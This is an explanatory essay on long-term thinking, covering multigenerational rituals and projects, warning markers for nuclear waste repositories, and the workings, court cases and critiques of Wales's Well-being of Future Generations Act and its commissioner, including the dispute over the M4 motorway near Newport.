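At Japan's Ise shrine, by contrast, carpenters rebuild the main wooden buildings on an adjoining plot about every twenty years, a custom that began in the seventh century. The design and the skills are therefore much older than the buildings. Twenty years is short enough for a carpenter to help with one rebuilding as an apprentice and direct a later one. Admirers sometimes overstate the custom's continuity, since civil war interrupted it for more than a century in the 1400s and 1500s. People could resume it because they still remembered what to do.

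In his *Psyche* guide, Fisher recommends several practices that readers can join. The oldest is cleaning the White Horse of Uffington, a chalk figure about 3,000 years old on an English hillside. Grass would soon cover it without this work, and the London branch of the Long Now Foundation makes an annual trip to help. Nobody knows why Bronze Age people made the horse, and the people who clean it today have their own reasons. Its original meaning was lost even though about a hundred generations maintained it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes a ritual will pass on an intention.

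Other examples are recent. In Utrecht, a stonemason adds one letter to a poem in the cobblestones every Saturday, with members of the public as sponsors. A line of a hundred letters takes almost two years. In Oslo, the artist Katie Paterson's Future Library collects one manuscript a year from authors such as Margaret Atwood. It will publish them all in 2114, on paper made from trees now growing outside the city. Future Library is one of 29 projects in an association of long-term art, according to the United Nations University.

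Fisher attended the Future Library's ceremony in 2022, when Tsitsi Dangarembga and Karl Ove Knausgaard handed over their manuscripts in the forest. He writes in *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* that 200 to 300 people came. Almost no adult there will live to read the books, but nobody he met seemed to regard this as a sacrifice. They valued spending the morning together. Like Salisbury, and perhaps Rose's breweries, the Future Library gives its supporters something now. This makes it more likely to last, but it also means that the large crowd is weak evidence that people are willing to give anything up for those alive in 2114.

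The longest of these projects is the Time Pyramid in the German town of Wemding, which Fisher gave his Guernsey audience as an example of cathedral thinking. The plan is to lay 120 concrete blocks, one every ten years. The first was laid in 1993, so the last is due in 3183. Four blocks were in place after the 2023 ceremony, and the next is due in September 2033.

Even a reliable tradition can fail over so many repetitions. Suppose each of the remaining 116 ceremonies has a 99 per cent chance of taking place on time. The chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 116, or about 31 per cent. The real odds may be better or worse. A missed ceremony would not necessarily end the tradition, because later people could catch up, as at Ise, if they still knew about the plan and cared enough to continue it.

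### Should we warn people about nuclear waste?

Nuclear waste is a harder case because nobody enjoys looking after it. Fisher counts it among our "malignant heirlooms" but has written little about how to mark it, so the ideas below come from other people. The selected work on his website includes no article on the subject, and the *Psyche* guide mentions nuclear waste only when recommending a book by the anthropologist Vincent Ialenti.

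Much of the difficulty comes from plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,100 years. About 75 per cent remains after 10,000 years, the period that American planners usually consider, and about 6 per cent remains after 100,000 years. Other elements decay much faster. One with a half-life of 30 years falls to about a thousandth of its original amount in 300 years, so part of the danger passes while written records may still exist.

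In 1980 the US Department of Energy set up the Human Interference Task Force to find a way to warn people for 10,000 years not to mine or drill at a nuclear waste repository unless they understood the consequences. Thomas Sebeok, a scholar of signs and symbols, wrote a report for it in 1984 (Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025)). He doubted that any single message would stay intelligible for so long, so he proposed that people rewrite the warning at intervals and that an "atomic priesthood" use ritual and legend to keep others away. Another proposal from the period, the "ray cat", was to breed cats that change colour near radiation and to spread folklore telling people to flee from cats that had changed colour. Both ideas rely on people continuing a practice, and a priesthood might forget its purpose, as the keepers of the White Horse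 have.

In 1993, Sandia National Laboratories published a report on warning markers for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico for waste from the American nuclear weapons programme. Workers there put the waste about 650 metres down in a thick bed of salt, which slowly closes around it (New England Review). They have moved roughly 185,000 containers underground so far, according to *Landscape Entrusted*. Sandia's experts considered monuments that would feel threatening to people who could not read, including a field of giant spikes called the "Landscape of Thorns". They also drafted a message containing the words "This place is not a place of honor", which *Nuclear Waste & Optimism* quotes. The *Slate* writer Juliet Lapidos thought the resulting plan was elaborate and futile (Physics Today's *Labeling nuclear waste for the future*).

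A frightening monument might even attract people. Something Good compares it to the Valley of the Kings, where robbers saw impressive tombs and guessed correctly that they held treasure. People rarely go to great trouble to defend rubbish, so a later visitor could conclude that the thorns protect something valuable. The best argument for leaving a site unmarked is that a marker might give people a reason to dig through hundreds of metres of rock, which few would otherwise do. Scientific American imagines a girl called Feloo who lives on the tundra thousands of years from now, unaware of the Canadian waste 500 metres below her and unharmed by it.

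The argument is weaker where people have other reasons to drill. The New Mexico site lies in a region rich in oil, gas and potash, and a company looking for them could hit the waste by accident. Silence also conflicts with Fisher's principle that we should leave later people a choice, since they can't choose to avoid a danger we have hidden. The task force's aim fits the principle better, because it would let informed people dig if they wished. A sensible compromise would be to keep detailed records in many archives and put only modest markers on the site, though this would fail if the archives disappeared and the markers became unreadable.

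Finland's Onkalo repository, on the island of Olkiluoto, is designed to stay safe without anyone looking after it. Its operators plan to put spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in the bedrock. Ialenti spent 32 months with the experts trying to show this would work, and recorded 121 interviews. He told the Long Now Foundation that they relied on several independent kinds of evidence, so that one wrong assumption would not ruin the case. Some modelled how radioactive material might move through groundwater. Others studied old objects in similar conditions, including Roman nails, a bronze cannon from a seventeenth-century Swedish warship and a 2,100-year-old body preserved in clay in China. They also used a Greenland ice sheet to get an idea of what Finland would be like in a future ice age.

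The experts treat this "safety case" as unfinished. The first major version dates from 1985 and the one Ialenti studied from 2012, and the experts planned to keep issuing new ones throughout the century. Onkalo should need no care, but the practice is to keep checking it for as long as there are people to do so. In April 2025 it was ready to begin operations, more than twenty years after construction started (Freethought Blogs' *New on OnlySky* (2025)). Filling it should take about a century, so most of the people who will seal the tunnels have not been born.

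## Future generations commissioners and the Welsh Act

Finland's nuclear experts keep checking their assumptions because that is their job, but most governments give nobody the job of asking how a budget or planning decision will affect people in 2100. A future generations commissioner is a public official whose job is to represent the interests of people not yet born. Wales has had one since 2016, along with a law that requires public bodies to take those interests into account.

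Fisher took an interest in the idea before he wrote his book. At the Hay Festival in 2019 he filmed a session on the political rights of future generations with Sophie Howe, then the Welsh commissioner, the philosopher Roman Krznaric and the astronomer Martin Rees. The speakers made the arguments that day, and Fisher's own commitments, to better institutions and a democratic long view, are more general. He also discussed policy in a long interview, FUTURES Podcast's *The Long View w/ Richard Fisher* (2023). None of this commits him to an office with a particular set of powers. But his principle of leaving later people a choice suggests that a commissioner's first task would be to object when a government is about to do something irreversible.

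### What the Welsh Act requires

The National Assembly for Wales, now called the Senedd, passed the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act in 2015. The Act binds the Welsh Government, local councils, health boards and other listed bodies. It gives them seven goals, listed in the Welsh Government's *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 Essentials Guide* (2024): a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, a Wales of cohesive communities, and one with a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. Each body must choose objectives that contribute as much as possible to these goals and take reasonable steps to meet them. In doing so, it must meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs.

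The Act also lists five "ways of working": long-term thinking, prevention, integration, collaboration and involvement. Suppose a river floods a town every few winters and the council has to decide what to do. The council should weigh this year's repairs against the town's needs in fifty years (long-term) and ask whether planting trees upstream would prevent the floods (prevention). It should check how the trees would affect farming, jobs and its other objectives (integration), work with the landowners and the environmental regulator (collaboration), and bring residents in while the plan can still change (involvement). The council may still decide to spend the money on repairs after doing all this. The Act does not rank the seven goals either, so it is legally unclear whether a project that makes Wales more prosperous but less resilient should go ahead.

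The commissioner's main duties are to promote this approach and to encourage public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. Derek Walker, who succeeded Howe in 2023, can give advice, carry out research and speak in public, as he did when he called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales. His strongest power, under section 20 of the Act, is to investigate a public body and make recommendations. The body must cooperate and reply. It must also take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or decides on a different course of action. A council can therefore reject a recommendation in favour of its own plan if it explains why, and the Act sets no penalty.

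Howe carried out two of these reviews. Walker had not begun one when the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee reported on the Act in March 2026, though his office has since listed a *Section 20 Review* (2026) called Project Ynni, after the Welsh word for energy. Limited funding is part of the reason there have been so few. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner's office gets £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or about £1 for every £19,000. Reviews cost extra, and Howe used to save up for them. According to the committee's *Fit for the Future* (2026), new accounting rules stop Walker from holding reserves, so he has to ask ministers to fund investigations that may be about them.

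A second official, the Auditor General for Wales, examines whether public bodies apply the sustainable development principle when they set their objectives and take steps to meet them. The current Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, told the committee that he is mostly confined to examining how bodies set objectives, and asked for a wider duty to look at how they carry out the Act as a whole.

People who think a public body has broken the Act can go to court, but campaigners told the committee that nobody had yet used the Act to overturn a decision. The High Court refused to let a case go ahead when opponents of the closure of Cymer Afan Comprehensive School, in south Wales, relied on the Act. Mrs Justice Lambert regarded the duty as a general, aspirational target that gives individuals no rights. Attempts to use the Act against new fast-food outlets have also failed. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar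 at Cardiff University, is more hopeful, and told the committee that judges could review whether a body had taken account of the five ways of working, as they already do with similar duties in environmental law. But these duties concern procedure, so if a court sent a decision back to a council, the council could go through the five ways of working properly and make the same decision again.

### The motorway that Wales did not build

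The M4 is the main road into south Wales, and traffic regularly backs up where it passes Newport. The Welsh Government proposed a new 23-kilometre stretch of motorway south of the city, known as the black route. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic landscape of drainage channels with legally protected wildlife. The BBC (2019) put the cost at £1.4 billion.

Ministers had chosen the scheme in 2014, before the Act existed. At a public inquiry, their witness argued that they had in effect followed the five ways of working anyway. Planners had assessed flood risk over 100 years, for instance, and economic effects over 60. Howe (2017), in *Full Proof of Evidence of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales*, rejected this, arguing that a long assessment period was not enough if the planners had ignored how self-driving cars, flexible working and climate targets might change the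 need for the road. She accused the government of "retrofitting" the principles to a decision it had already taken. She also asked whether the government could prevent congestion by spending the money on better trains, buses and cycle routes instead.

Howe relied on forecasts as much as the road's supporters did. One came from a robotics expert who thought that children born in 2017 would never drive. Howe also expected more people to work flexibly, which looks more accurate since the pandemic, but she could not have foreseen the pandemic. Anyone who speaks for people in 2060 has to guess how they will live, and the Act doesn't give a commissioner a better way to do this than a traffic engineer has.

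The inquiry sat for 83 days. The inspector recommended that the road go ahead with some modifications, and judged it at least sound value for money and probably good value. Mark Drakeford, the First Minister, rejected the road on 4 June 2019. His decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (2019), gives two reasons. The Cabinet had decided in April that it could not afford the road, so there was no case for forcing people to sell their land. Drakeford would also have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to the Gwent Levels.

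Howe called the decision brave and said the government had taken account of current and future generations. But the Act probably did not decide the matter. Drakeford listed the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires it to have, among the things he had considered, but a First Minister could have refused on grounds of cost or wildlife without any such law. The inspector had also heard Howe's case and still recommended approval. Within weeks of the decision, Howe had arranged a meeting with the government to discuss "fundamental differences" in how they read the Act, according to Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*. Most plausibly, the Act gave Howe a platform, and her opposition made it easier for Drakeford to reject a project with strong business support.

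The question remains open despite the refusal. Plaid Cymru replaced Labour in government after the Senedd election of May 2026. The new government ruled out the black route, although its leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, had said during the campaign that he supported building some new road to ease the congestion. On 6 October Walker cited the summer's heat and wildfires and urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road* (2026) reported that ministers announced an 18-month study of road improvements later that day. The options may still include a new motorway south of Newport.

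The transport blogger Ames (2026), in *In search of the least best solution*, notes that the review behind this announcement excluded tolls and road charging from the start, on the grounds that the government was not pursuing them. Howe made a similar complaint in 2017, that officials had settled on a type of answer before they asked the question. Labour, which passed the Act and whose own First Minister rejected the road seven years ago, has gone further and is now campaigning to build one. Its Welsh leader, Ken Skates, to whom Howe addressed her first objections in June 2016, wants an amended version of the black route and says there is "no other option on the table" (Ames (2026), in *Newport M4 congestion*). On 21 October, the party put a motion to the Senedd calling the government's plans inadequate.

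### What the official reviews found

Both watchdogs reported in April 2025, ten years after the Act became law. According to Wales247, Walker's report made 50 recommendations and warned that Wales was not on course to meet its long-term goals on nature, climate and health. He told the BBC that he had been "frustrated at progress" (*Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*). The Auditor General for Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that the Act had changed conversations and some day-to-day decisions, but was not driving the "system-wide change" it was meant to drive. Some public bodies had given the Act little or no explicit thought, and the health service had "some way to go" in applying it.

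Walker and Crompton, the two officials who oversee the Act, agreed that Wales spends too little on preventing problems. Walker asked the government to set aside a protected and growing sum for prevention, and Crompton suggested further ways to encourage such spending. The government rejected both recommendations. It argued that councils want freedom over their own budgets and that nobody can cleanly separate preventive spending from the rest. These are reasonable points, since a school or a warm house prevents illness too. Still, prevention is one of the Act's five ways of working, and ministers could decline both officials' requests for money to support it.

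The Senedd committee took evidence from May to December 2025 and involved nearly 350 members of the public. Few of them had heard of the Act. They liked its aims once someone had explained them, but many said that public bodies consulted them for show and then ignored their views. The office's own survey, reported in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), had much more positive results, but it covered stakeholders, who are the people most likely to deal with the office. Among them, 86 per cent had a positive impression of the office and more than 80 per cent had a good understanding of the Act.

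The committee concluded that progress was mixed and too slow. It asked the next government to finish a rapid review by June 2027 and to change the law before the 2030 election. It proposed that ministers consider allowing the commissioner to take public bodies to court, and it wanted the Senedd, rather than ministers, to appoint and pay future commissioners. The Labour government of the time had seen no need for tougher enforcement, and the decision now falls to Plaid Cymru.

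Neither critics nor admirers can say what Wales would have been like without the Act. The Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* made 20 assessments of progress towards national milestones, half of which showed improvement since 2015. Greenhouse gas emissions fell, for example, but they also fell in the rest of Britain. The economists who studied quarterly reporting could compare companies that came under the rule at different times, but this method is difficult to use in Wales because most public bodies came under the Act together. Researchers could still check whether spending on prevention changed at the bodies that joined later. The government has hired an academic to design an evaluation but had not committed to carrying one out before the election.

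### Would a stronger commissioner survive?

Supporters argue that somebody in government should have the duty to raise the interests of future generations, because people born in 2080 will live with today's decisions but no politician loses a vote by neglecting them. They also say that the Act works by changing habits. Wales's National Infrastructure Commission told the Senedd committee that the Act had led to new teams and decision-making processes that give more prominence to the long term. Organisations outside its scope, including the Football Association of Wales and a building society, have taken up its ideas voluntarily. This evidence is modest, but they probably would not have done so if the Act were only paperwork.

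The most common objection to the Act is that it can't be enforced effectively. The association representing Welsh councils told the committee that the law contains no obvious way to test whether a policy advances the goals, and no consequences if it doesn't. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, replied that enforceable rights had been left out intentionally. Howe and Crompton also preferred encouraging cultural change to toughening enforcement, and Walker wanted any new enforcement mechanism to protect that approach. The Welsh NHS Confederation and others feared that stricter rules would replace collaboration with compliance. Howe added that the threat of a section 20 review had sometimes been enough to get a body to act.

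They can also cite Israel's experience. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from the government and delay a bill while he prepared an opinion on it. The Knesset appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and it abolished the post in 2010. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, told the Senedd committee that the commissioner's considerable powers had led to the commission's closure, and politicians do have a motive to remove someone who can delay legislation on behalf of people who don't vote.

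Hungary's parliament set up a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2007, with powers to investigate environmental harm and intervene in court. In 2012, a new constitution merged the office into a single human rights ombudsman's office, where a deputy has handled future generations since. The deputy can still investigate but has to work largely through the head of the office. The change shows that a government with a large enough majority can demote such a body without having to argue against protecting future generations. It is not evidence of retaliation against this ombudsman, because the government merged the other specialist ombudsmen at the same time.

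The Welsh office has outlasted the Israeli one and survived a change of governing party. It may have lasted because it is weak. A commissioner who can only advise constrains ministers little, so they have little reason to abolish the post, and they can use its budget to discourage criticism. Three countries are too few to prove that strong powers lead to abolition, and the committee's proposal is a sensible way to test this. The power to bring a court case would be far milder than Shoham's power to delay a bill, since a judge would decide whether the commissioner was right. Moving the budget to the Senedd would matter at least as much, because it would remove the easiest way for ministers to punish a commissioner they disliked.

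Another complaint is about bureaucracy. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the committee, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise" (Caerphilly Observer). Every five years, local boards of public bodies must assess the well-being of their area and write a plan to improve it. The Vale of Glamorgan council said that this preparation takes up nearly half of each cycle, which leaves officials less time to act for the long term. Crompton answers that long-term thinking saves money, because services that fail to meet people's needs cost more later. The committee wants to cut duplicated reports. Both replies address the burden of paperwork, but not what the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, calls "future-generations washing", in which a public body uses the language of the Act to describe what it was going to do anyway.

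Some critics object on democratic grounds that nobody elects the commissioner and that people in 2080 cannot complain if the commissioner misrepresents them. The office's annual report for 2025–26 opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imagined ten-year-old in 2050, who thanks today's Welsh people for their bold choices.

The technique resembles the story of the young woman in 2105 that made people pick up more environmental brochures. But the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales invented the child in its *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), and she agrees with the office about everything. A real ten-year-old in 2050 might disagree with it and wish that Wales had built the motorway.

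The usual reply is that the commissioner only advises, while elected politicians make the decisions, as Drakeford did. This is a good reply, but it depends on the commissioner's lack of power, which other critics want to correct. If commissioners could go to court, an unelected official would be asking an unelected judge to apply goals that Antoniw considers nebulous. The vaguer the goals are, the more the result would depend on the judge. Limiting such cases to procedure would address most of this concern. Ministers would have to show that they had considered the long term, but they could still build the road.
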